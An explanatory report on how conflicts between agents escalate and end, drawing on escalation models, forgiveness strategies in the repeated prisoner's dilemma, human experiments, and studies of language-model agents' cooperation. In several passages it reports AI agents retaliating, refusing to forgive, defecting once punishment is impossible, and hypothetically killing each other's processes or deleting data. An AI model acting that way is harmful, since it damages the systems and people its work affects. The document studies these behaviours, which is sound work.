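The estimate is uncertain for two reasons. First, the correlation between the model's predictions and the actual shootings was only 0.20, so the model is poor at predicting where and when the next one will happen. Second, in all such models, events that cluster because they share a cause can look as if they triggered one another. Mohler (2013), in *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data*, tries to separate shared causes from triggering by letting the background rate rise and fall at random. The same confusion could arise with agents. If a server slows down, ten agents might start killing each other's processes within a minute, and the log would look like retaliation even if every agent was responding to the slow server.

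### When calm and hostility are both stable

With a fixed gain, the response is always the same multiple of the provocation. But many people let a minor insult pass, react strongly to a serious one, and react only slightly more strongly to an outrage. A graph of their reaction against the size of the provocation is S-shaped, flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

An S-shaped reaction can make the same pair of agents peaceful or hostile depending on how their conflict started. For illustration, suppose each agent answers an act of severity s with one of severity 10s²/(s² + 16). Two first acts of nearly equal severity lead to these replies:

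| First act | Severity of the next nine replies |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, then practically 0 |
| 2.2 | 2.3, 2.5, 2.8, 3.4, 4.1, 5.2, 6.2, 7.1, 7.6 |

The tipping point is 2. Hostility below that level fades, and hostility above it grows until it levels off at 8, leaving the agents in a standing feud. The feud is harder to end than to start, because an act just above 2 can start it, but ending it requires softening a reply from 8 to below 2. A moderate concession has no lasting effect. If one agent softens a single reply from 8 to 5, the other answers with 6.1 and the feud climbs back to 8. A reply of 1.5 would let it die out. With a fixed gain, by contrast, any softening lowers all later acts in proportion.

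Liebovitch, Naudot and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamics of two-actor cooperation-competition conflict models*, build a model with this property for two people, groups or nations. Each actor's state can be friendly (a positive number) or hostile (a negative one). In their main examples, the first actor's state changes according to

dx/dt = −0.9x + c × tanh(y)

and the second actor's according to the same equation with x and y exchanged. The first term pulls the actor back to neutral. In the second, tanh is an S-shaped curve that follows the other actor's state closely when it is near zero and levels off at 1 or −1. The number c is the strength of the influence. When c is positive, friendliness breeds friendliness and hostility breeds hostility. Liebovitch and colleagues call this cooperation, but it covers retaliation too.

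If c is 0.5, the pull to neutral is stronger than the influence and both actors end up neutral. The threshold is 0.9, where the pull and the influence are equally strong and the gain close to neutral is 1. If c is 3, neutrality is no longer stable. Two actors who start at 1 and 2 become friendly, while two who start at 1 and −2 become hostile, and in both cases they settle about 3.3 from neutral.

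Because the actors are identical, both end up friendly if their starting states add up to more than zero, and hostile if the sum is below zero. A shock to a friendly pair therefore causes lasting hostility only if it makes the sum negative. Suppose both actors are at rest at 3.3 when an incident turns one of them hostile. If its state drops to −3, the pair becomes friendly again, but if it drops to −4, both become hostile and stay that way long after the incident, so an observer who arrived later would find no current cause for the feud.

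Liebovitch and colleagues also find that one actor can end the deadlock on its own by reversing the sign of its response. The two actors then swing between friendliness and hostility and settle at neutral, however strongly they influence each other. But the actor that reversed its response would answer friendliness with hostility as well as hostility with friendliness, so this is hard to recommend as a policy for an agent.

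Delays don't remove the two stable states. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues show that in systems of this type, a stable level stays stable under any bounded delay, at least for starting points within a certain range around it. Slower responses alone would therefore not end a stable feud between two agents.

It is uncertain how often real conflicts work like this. Pruitt and Nowak (2014), in *Attractor landscapes and reaction functions in escalation and de-escalation*, compare S-shaped reactions with a model that treats calm and hostility as two valleys that a conflict can roll between. The valley model is easier to picture and includes resistance to escalation, while the reaction curves show which side's behaviour produces the valleys. They offer seven testable hypotheses, but at the time they knew of only one study with real-life measurements, and nobody had yet designed laboratory tasks to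 test the hypotheses.

### How well the equations fit real conflicts

Richardson's equations have had more testing, with mostly disappointing results. Richardson took the exponential growth in the two European alliances' military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for the equations. But Smith points out that spending can grow exponentially for other reasons. A country's arms industry may push for more spending each year, or both sides may be reacting to a third country.

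Later researchers looked for the reactions directly, and Smith reports that most surveys of their work find only limited evidence. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a fairly stable pattern of mutual reaction, which seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Results also depend on what researchers measure. Kadera, Crescenzi and Zinnes (2020), in *Richardson and the Study of Dynamic Conflict Processes*, cite a 1981 study that found no reaction between rivals and a 1984 study that found one between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1984 study looked at how each side perceived the gap in weapons stockpiles, not just at budgets. Smith warns that with so many measures to choose from, researchers can keep searching until one confirms what they already believed.

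Beckmann and colleagues tested the equations on the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000. They used a database of news events that scores each action by how hostile or cooperative it is. Each country's actions helped predict the other's, which is consistent with the equations' reaction terms. But a country's own accumulated hostility did not help predict what it did next, so they found no sign of fatigue. Hostility came in three large peaks that matched military campaigns, and the rainy season slowed the fighting because vehicles got stuck.

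The evidence comes from only one war, and the measure of accumulated hostility is crude because it adds up daily scores without letting old ones fade. Still, fatigue makes the model settle down. If retaliation is real and fatigue is not, the equations explain escalation but not its end, which would need another cause, such as muddy ground.

Even a good model of arms races would be of little use for explaining war. Diehl reports that Richardson found historians mentioning an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Reactions may also be weaker in volatile periods, when they matter most. Kadera, Crescenzi and Zinnes describe a study of three long rivalries, including the one between India and Pakistan, in which the sides answered each other in kind mainly during calmer periods. In volatile periods, each side's behaviour was harder to predict from the other's last move,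 so a model with a fixed gain would have predicted it poorly.

Richardson's arithmetic still applies when reactions follow a rule. He thought the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they are less suited to governments, which sometimes do. The Amazon programs simply followed their rules, and Eisen could work out their gains from the prices to several decimal places. For simple automated systems, multiplying the gains before switching the systems on is an easy and reliable way to check whether retaliation will die out.

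A language-model agent's gain is harder to determine because nobody writes it into the code. An experimenter can estimate it by varying the provocation and measuring how much the reply changes. In the 2026 number-picking test, the experimenters staged a betrayal and then a conciliatory gesture. The provocation fell by 3.125 between the two rounds and the reply fell by 1.25, which suggests a gain of 0.4. Two or three agents with that gain would calm down quickly, but four would not. The estimate is based on just two replies, and the second may have reflected the memory of the betrayal as well as the gesture, so the same agent could well have a higher gain after a longer quarrel.

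## How much forgiveness does it take to end a feud that began by mistake?

Two tit-for-tat players answer each defection with exactly one more, so their feud neither fades nor grows. If either player sometimes lets a defection pass, the feud will eventually end. But a player who lets too many pass gives others a reason to defect on purpose.

### What rare errors cost

In the six-round example, each tit-for-tat player lost 3 points because of one mistaken defection. Over a long game the loss per round is larger, because more errors follow the first. Two tit-for-tat players are always in one of three patterns: both cooperate, they take turns defecting, or both defect. Each pattern continues until the next error. If both are cooperating or both are defecting, an error makes them start taking turns. If they are taking turns, an error is equally likely to lead to both cooperating or both defecting.

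In the long run, the players therefore both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, take turns defecting in half of them and both defect in the remaining quarter. Each earns ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Patrick Grim (1996) points out in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* that two players who chose every move by tossing a coin would earn the same.

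The error rate doesn't appear in this calculation. If 1% of moves go wrong, each pattern lasts about 50 rounds. If one in a million goes wrong, each lasts about 500,000 rounds, but the players still spend the same share of their time in each pattern. This fits Molander's (1985) finding, in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. A short game may well end before the first error, so the figure of 2.25 applies only to players who meet far more often than they make mistakes. Two agents that act once a second would play 500,000 rounds in about six days.

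### How generosity shortens a feud

Generosity, written g, is the probability of cooperating after the other player has defected. Strict tit for tat has a generosity of 0. Suppose two players each have generosity g and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates with probability 1 − g. A second retaliation requires both players to pass up a chance to forgive, which has probability (1 − g)², and so on. If no further errors occur, the expected number of retaliations is

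(1 − g) + (1 − g)² + (1 − g)³ + … = (1 − g)/g.

With g = 1/3, the average feud has two retaliations. About 13% of feuds reach five, and fewer than 2% reach ten. In terms of the self-exciting models, each defection triggers 1 − g further defections on average, so any generosity above zero makes the feud die out eventually.

A feud can end even if only one player forgives. When a strict tit-for-tat player meets one who forgives a third of defections (g = 1/3), a feud averages four retaliations if the strict player made the mistake and five if the generous one did. Generosity can't end a feud with a Grim Trigger player, who never forgives.

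The table compares levels of generosity. The third column gives the long-run score when both players are equally generous and 1% of their moves go wrong. The last two columns give the results against a player who always defects, with no errors.

| Generosity | Average retaliations after one error | Points a round with an equally generous partner | Points a round against a constant defector | The defector's points a round |
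|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.91 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 2.98 | 0.33 | 3.67 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers nearly nine tenths of the points that two strict players lose to noise. Forgiving one in three adds only another 0.06 points a round, because at this error rate the players already cooperate most of the time. The number of retaliations falls much more, from nine to two. For agents whose hostile acts do lasting damage, such as deleting data, this drop probably matters more than the average score.

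### How much generosity a player can afford

Two kinds of opportunist might exploit a generous player. The first defects now and then, accepts any punishment and goes back to cooperating. With the standard payoffs, each defection earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. The generous player forgives with probability g and otherwise retaliates in the next round, which leaves the opportunist with 0 points instead of 3. The average loss from retaliation is therefore 3 × (1 − g), which is at least 2 as long as g is no higher than 1/3.

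The other opportunist always defects. It earns 5 points when the generous player forgives and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4g. That exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation only if g is above 1/2, so the occasional cheat sets the tighter limit on g.

Molander, and later the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund, combined the two conditions. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The most generosity a player can afford is the smaller of two numbers:

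g = min { 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the two numbers are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3.

The formula applies to a game with no expected end. If each round counts for only w times as much as the one before, punishment in the next round deters less, and the limit on forgiveness for the standard payoffs falls to 1 − 2/(3w). The limit is 0.24 when w is 7/8 and zero when w is 2/3, which is also the lowest value at which Axelrod's condition for tit for tat holds. Agents that expect to deal with each other only briefly can therefore safely forgive only a small share of defections.

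At g = 1/3, an opponent that wants points has no reason to keep attacking, because it would earn 3 points a round by cooperating and 2.33 by always defecting. The usual objection to forgiveness is that it invites exploitation, and a constant defector does exploit the generous player, which earns 0.67 a round. Strict tit for tat would have held both to 1.

This reassurance doesn't apply to an opponent whose goal isn't points. An agent told to move a website to a new database will keep trying however few points it earns, and the generous player will lose a third of a point every round until the conflict ends. One remedy is to forgive only what looks like an accident. Au and Nau's *Accident or Intention* describes a program that looks for anomalies in the other player's behaviour and waits a few moves before deciding whether a defection was a mistake. The program came third among 165 contestants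 in a noisy tournament in 2005.

Generosity also has to survive in a population where successful strategies spread. In simulations from 1992, Nowak and Sigmund let 100 strategies with random errors compete. Constant defectors usually took over, unless the starting population included a strategy close to tit for tat. In that case, the tit-for-tat players eventually outcompeted the defectors and were then replaced by players with a generosity of about 1/3.

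Grim repeated the simulation with 121 strategies and saw the same succession. Near-perfect tit for tat had effectively eliminated the defectors by generation 250. Strategies with generosity 0.1, then 0.2, and finally 0.3 took over in turn. But before it rose, the 0.3 strategy had shrunk to less than a trillionth of its original share. Grim calculates that a real population would need hundreds of trillions of members for even one player with that strategy to survive the decline.

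Grim also placed the players on a grid, where each met only its neighbours and copied the most successful of them. The best generosity there was about 2/3, twice the formula's limit. A player that always defects earns 3.67 points a round against someone this generous, so this much forgiveness presumably works only where most of a generous player's neighbours are also generous.

### Accepting blame, or changing course

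Generosity doesn't require anyone to know who made the mistake. A player who knows the mistake was their own can use contrition, which means accepting the punishment without retaliating. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, analyse a version called contrite tit for tat, in which each player is in good or bad standing. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and recovers by cooperating. A player in good standing can punish one in bad standing without losing that good standing. Contrite tit for tat defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not.

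The win-stay, lose-shift rule, also known as Pavlov, pays no attention to blame. A player repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 points, and changes it after earning 0 or 1. This amounts to cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Both rules repair a single error by round 3:

| Round | Two contrite tit-for-tat players | Two Pavlov players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A defects by mistake, B cooperates | A defects by mistake, B cooperates |
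| 2 | A cooperates, B defects as punishment | A and B both defect |
| 3 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

Compared with steady cooperation, a pair using contrition loses 2 points, shared equally. A pair using Pavlov loses 5 points, all from the victim's score. Over the first two rounds, A earns 6 points, as much as by cooperating, while B earns 1. A pair using generosity at 1/3 loses 3 points on average.

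Contrite tit for tat also resists exploitation as well as strict tit for tat does, since both soon hold a constant defector to 1 point a round. Pavlov does much worse because it returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection. Against a constant defector, it averages half a point a round, while the defector averages 3, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation.

Contrition repairs only errors the culprit knows about. Suppose B mistakes a cooperative move by A for a defection. B punishes A and considers this justified. A knows that it cooperated, so it regards B's move as an unprovoked attack and punishes B in turn. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two then take turns defecting, as in an ordinary tit-for-tat feud. Pavlov recovers from the same misunderstanding because its moves don't depend on who was to blame.

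An agent that deletes the wrong file can find the deletion in its own log, so contrition is possible. An agent that forgets to release a lock, or whose message gets lost, may have no sign that it did anything wrong, so it will think the other agent started the fight.

Pavlov has a different problem with software agents, which often take turns rather than act simultaneously. In *Optimality Under Noise*, Neill (2001) shows that when two Pavlov players alternate, a single error puts them in a cycle of six turns, four of them defections, and they never return to steady cooperation. Generosity works equally well when players take turns, because each player still responds to the other's last act and still forgives a defection with probability g.

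Boerlijst and colleagues also let these rules evolve among many others, starting with a population of constant defectors. In 100 simulations with a temptation payoff of 3.5 instead of 5, 71 populations ended with contrite tit for tat or close variants of it and 20 with Pavlov or its variants. The other nine kept alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Players sometimes made the wrong move by mistake but never misread a move, so the simulations tested contrition only on errors it can repair.

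### Tournaments with noise

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament with noise. Tit for tat performed rather poorly, while it was quite effective for a strategy to cooperate more than its partner did. Only 13 strategies competed, according to a list of past tournaments in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017).

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. Pavlov was not robust. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat was even better when they had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

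Whether contrition ends a feud depends on the partner. If a contrite player defects by mistake against strict tit for tat, it accepts one punishment and the feud ends. But if the strict player makes the mistake, the contrite player punishes it, and the strict player copies that defection, which the contrite player treats as a new provocation. Contrition therefore repairs only half the errors against strict tit for tat, whereas generosity can repair both kinds. When both players are contrite, whoever made the mistake accepts the punishment, and cooperation resumes.

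In *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers simulated players on a grid who needed points to survive and reproduce. Harsher conditions favoured more generosity. Contrite players did best when mistakes were more frequent or the population had more potential defectors. This fits Wu and Axelrod's finding that contrition carries less risk of exploitation.

More recent evidence goes against generosity. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving code of the 63 programs submitted to that tournament. Without errors, tit for tat still won about 63% of 25,000 repetitions. With a 1% chance of error on each move, it dropped out of the top ten, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, less than tit for tat's 70%. Strategies that cooperated less than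 their partners tended to do better, the opposite of what Bendor and colleagues found.

The mix of programs in the tournament may explain the difference. People wrote these 63 programs for a game without errors, and Knight and colleagues say it is not entirely fair to judge them under noise. A tournament also ranks strategies by points, not by how quickly they end feuds, so a program can finish high by exploiting forgiving opponents even if it prolongs its conflicts.

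Otto Borufsen's entry in that field combined forgiveness with a check on its opponent. It normally played much like tit for tat, but it had ways to escape from alternating and mutual defection. Every 25 moves it examined how often the other player had cooperated, and it switched to defecting if that player seemed random or highly hostile. It came tenth in the noisy tournament, ahead of tit for tat.

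More frequent errors can favor less forgiveness. In *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, Ioannou (2013) evolved simple programs that sometimes made the wrong move or misread the other player's. As errors became more likely, the programs that prevailed tolerated fewer defections and cooperated less. When errors are very common, a player's moves are a poor guide to its intentions, so cooperating does less to encourage cooperation in return.

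### What people do when mistakes are possible

In the experiments by Van Lange and colleagues, participants exchanged coins with programmed partners. Some partners returned exactly as many coins as they had received, and others returned one more. Under noise, participants cooperated more with the generous partners, and the extra coin overcame the damage that noise had done to cooperation.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied which strategies people choose. They had 384 volunteers at Harvard play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against strangers in 2009 and 2010. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main experiments, each move had a 1/8 chance of turning into its opposite. Players learned when this happened to their own moves but not when it happened to their partner's.

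A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the group. For payoffs of this form, the limit on generosity in a long game is 1 minus the ratio of points lost to points gained, which rises from 1/3 when the partner gains 3 points to 3/4 when the partner gains 8. Players also tended to return to cooperation more often after punishing a partner when the gain was larger. They did so 15% of the time when it was 3 points, 18% when it was 4, and about a third of the time when it was 5 or 8.

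Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate for the groups with the highest benefit. They estimated how many people used lenient strategies, which let a first defection pass, and how many used forgiving ones, though a strategy can be both.

| Chance of error per move | Moves that were cooperative | Cooperated right after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing | Lenient strategies | Forgiving strategies |
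|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78% | 42% | 19% | 40% | 53% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 82% | 78% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 63% | 57% |

People were much more patient when they knew that mistakes could happen, and many explained afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an error. But they were somewhat less patient at the higher error rate. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and left it for later research.

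To see whether patience helped, the researchers calculated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies people had used. With an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit of 8 points, the best strategy in use was tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. It earned 29.7 points, compared with 29.0 for tit for tat, 24.0 for Grim Trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. Yet an estimated 23% of players defected all the time, perhaps because they never cooperated long enough to learn what cooperation would earn them.

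Tit for two tats beat tit for tat by only about 2%. The games lasted eight rounds, which left little time for a long feud, so the gap might well be wider between agents that interact for thousands of rounds.

Forgiveness was less useful when the benefits of cooperation were smaller. When cooperation gave the partner 4 points, the best strategies in use were lenient but unforgiving: they waited for two or three consecutive rounds with a defection and then never cooperated again. When it gave only 3 points, constant defection earned the most. Leniency therefore helped in every group where the game could support cooperation, but returning to cooperation after a punishment helped only when the benefits were larger.

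Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016. FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists the attempt as successful, meaning the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The exact percentages didn't have to match.

Tit for two tats never punishes a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, because that player never defects twice in a row. This weakness hardly showed up in the experiment. With the standard payoffs, the alternating player averages 4 points a round and tit for two tats averages 1.5. Generous tit for tat avoids this problem by forgiving at random, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) points out, so an opponent can't tell which defections will go unpunished.

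Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that people used the alternating strategy, and suggest that such exploitation may not fit people's intuitions about cooperation. An agent trained to maximise its score might discover the strategy, so developers who make their agents as patient as these players should allow for opponents that exploit this patience.

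## Do language-model agents forgive in repeated games?

People playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma were more patient when they knew that a defection might be a mistake. A language model has learned from human writing, including game theory, so it might act like a patient person, like strict tit for tat, or like a player who calculates that defecting is to its advantage. Experimenters can find out by measuring the model's generosity, which is how often it cooperates after the other player has defected.

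### GPT-4 after a single defection

The best-known study is *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as a preprint in May 2023. In it, GPT-4 and four other models of the time played ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. Before each move, a model read the rules, the payoffs and the history so far. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player earned nothing.

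GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After the defection, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. To test whether the wording caused this, Akata and colleagues changed the labels and order of the options, the currency, the length of the game and the cover story. GPT-4 still did not forgive in nearly every version.

GPT-4 may have kept defecting because it scored more points that way, rather than out of a grudge. The program cooperated in rounds 2 to 10 whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting in all nine rounds earned 90 points, while forgiving would have earned 72. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, the highest-scoring response. A partner that retaliated would have made a better test, because GPT-4 would then have lost points by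 refusing to forgive.

After a defection, GPT-4 started cooperating again if it was told that the other player could make mistakes, much as people do. Researchers also had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, but mainly to fix a different problem. In a game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options, GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred, even though by round 5 it could predict that its partner was alternating between the two. Predicting first helped it coordinate. It also led to more joint cooperation with human players, but this doesn't show that prediction makes GPT-4 forgive a defection.

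The early result still influences how researchers describe these systems. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites the preprint among its evidence that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, both for language models and for people. But newer models differ too much from one another for one description to fit them all.

### How newer models respond to a defection

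Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 51,906 trials of 38 games. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each pair of models played it five times, and models also played it against fixed programs such as tit for tat. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

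Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model, was also quick to retaliate. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a defection. If two players each forgave defections at that rate, one mistake would lead to about 21 retaliations on average, more than a ten-round game has room for. The 4.5% figure probably understates how readily the model would forgive a mistake, because it includes games against programs that always defect, which a sensible player would not forgive. Even so, it makes misleading one of the paper's illustrations, which shows the model cooperating after two defections in a row.

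GPT-5 Nano cooperated at most 2.7% of the time in any round, so it had almost no cooperation to return to. Cooperation also changes between model versions. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Developers would therefore need to measure how forgiving an agent is again after every upgrade.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used longer games and much smaller models. Five models played 30-round games against four programs, with 50 games per setting. Two programs were generous, and two were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the other player cooperating while taking the larger share. The researchers compared how often a model cooperated after mutual cooperation and after the program had exploited it.

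The three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, cooperated 49 percentage points less often after being exploited. The average for the other two hardly changed, but Gemma 3 cooperated 14 points less often and Llama 3.1 cooperated 28 points more often. An agent like Llama won't prolong a conflict, but an extortionist can exploit it round after round.

The reasoning model Qwen3 explained its defections with a short calculation. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. The calculation is correct for a single round but leaves out how the other player will respond in the next. Jung and colleagues then reminded the model that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. Qwen cooperated much more with the generous programs after that, but it did not become more forgiving.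 It still quickly stopped cooperating with the extortionate programs and retaliated about as sharply as before.

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise which of four strategies a player was following: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat or Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift). It was about 94% accurate on simulated players who made occasional errors. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models, with 40 games per setting in the main experiment. The most common label was Pavlov for GPT-4o (34.1%) and Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%), always cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%), and tit for tat for Mistral Large (29.9%).

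These shares are weak evidence about forgiveness. The strategies "always cooperate", "tit for tat" and "Pavlov" all make the same moves in a game where nobody defects, so no classifier can tell them apart there. Huynh and colleagues also warn that ten rounds may be too few for forgiveness to show. The paper contradicts itself about Llama, describing it as mostly playing "Pavlov" in the results but often playing "always defect" in the conclusion.

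### Tournaments between strategies that models wrote

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write complete strategies in plain language, which the models then turned into computer programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt. All 75 played each other in games of 1,000 rounds, and the tournament ran 20 times. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four Chinese models, this time using GPT-5.4 Mini to write all the programs.

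Neither paper gives a retaliation rate, but their cooperation figures allow a rough estimate. The table covers games without errors in which a model's cooperative strategies played against its aggressive ones.

| Model | How often the cooperative strategies cooperated | How often the aggressive strategies cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.8% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 8.7% |
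| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.4% | 29.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.4% | 32.0% |

For six of the eight models, the difference is 0.1 percentage points, or one round in a thousand. Strict tit for tat would produce this result, because it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim Trigger could produce it too. A generous strategy would have cooperated noticeably more than its opponent, as DeepSeek's did. If DeepSeek's cooperative strategies always returned cooperation, they forgave about one defection in eight. The other models' cooperative strategies seem never to defect first but to retaliate for almost every defection.

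The strategies then competed in simulated evolution. Each population had twelve agents, and copies of successful agents replaced the others until all twelve had the same attitude. When populations started with four agents of each attitude and there were no errors, DeepSeek's aggressive strategies took over 9% of populations and Qwen's took over 1%. This fits the idea that generosity helps aggressors, though it is only one comparison between two models.

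The first tournament also had a noisy version, in which each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. Averaged over the four models and three styles of prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 13% of populations without these errors and 29% with them, compared with 33% expected by chance. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, errors raised the figure from 42% to 65%, compared with 67% expected by chance. Errors therefore removed most of the advantage of cooperative and neutral strategies. Strict retaliation is a likely reason, but a 10% error rate would hurt any strategy that depends on steady cooperation.

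Newer models may cope slightly better with noise. In balanced populations, noise reduced cooperative takeovers by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an earlier study, but the difference is too small to rule out chance. The tournaments also use written strategies, so they don't test what happens when a model reads the history before every move and can reconsider mid-game whether the fight is worth continuing.

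### A betrayal followed by a concession

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Google's Gemini Pro picked a number each round in a test that included a staged betrayal and a later concession. The number was a firm's output in a two-firm market where the price falls as total output rises. Each firm's profit is its own output multiplied by the difference between 15 and total output. Combined profit is highest when each firm produces 3.75, but firms that pursue only their own profit end up producing 5 each.

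The profits suggest that the agent's return to cooperation is more revealing than its retaliation. The paper's analysis assumes that each output was a response to the other firm's output in the same round. On that assumption, the agent's output of 5 earned 21.9 against the betrayal, only 0.1 less than the most profitable response, so a selfish firm with no wish to punish would have done nearly the same. Its output of 3.75 earned 32.8 against the concession, when the most profitable response would have earned 39.1, so the agent gave up about 6 points of profit to restore cooperation.

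The researchers ran this test only once, and the agent returned to cooperation. An agent that did so in only one of every twenty runs would still have a 5% chance of doing so in a single run, so the test rules out very little. The concession was also unusually generous, since the other firm's output fell to 2.5, well below the cooperative level. The agent may also have simply been following instructions. The paper's sample prompt for cooperative play, written for a different game, tells the agent to match an opponent who bids low and to punish one who exploits it.

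### Why copies of one model can turn hostile together

Many companies will run several copies of the same model, and copies tend to make the same choices. Anthropic reports that agents who could communicate during a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Anthropic mentions this in one sentence and gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

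Anthropic thinks this happens because individual agents are "low variance". Two copies of a model differ only in what they have read and in the software around them, so if these are similar, the copies will act alike even when they have many options. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their version of a project the same name. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models.

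Suppose that each of ten agents has a 10% chance of defecting in a given round. If they decide independently, one defects per round on average, and all ten defect together about once in ten billion rounds. If they all reason identically, all ten defect together in about one round in ten, and none defects in the others. The average number of defections is the same, but when identical agents defect, no agent is left cooperating for the others to respond to.

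The end of a game can trigger this without any earlier conflict. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time through round 9 but never in round 10, when the other player could no longer punish it for defecting. Two copies that know the length of the game would therefore both defect in the last round. Similar reasoning could explain Anthropic's observation if its agents knew when the game would end.

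Whether copies of an agent return to cooperation after both defect depends on the rule they follow. Two tit-for-tat players who defect at the same time keep defecting, while two Pavlov players, or two contrite ones, cooperate again in the next round. Similarity can therefore help end a conflict, because copies that stop fighting tend to stop together.

### How much depends on the wording of the prompt

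All these results come from particular prompts, and small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, running each condition 30 times. They gave two copies of a model the same persona, a description of the character to play. The character is a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). They wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table.

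Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% of the time with the bullet list. The researchers also varied the framing of the game (neutral, moral or risk-focused language) and the format of the history shown to the models. The table shows the largest change in cooperation that each caused, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
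|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Persona format had statistically significant effects for all four models, but history format did only for GPT-5.2, so differences in how studies show models the history probably matter little.

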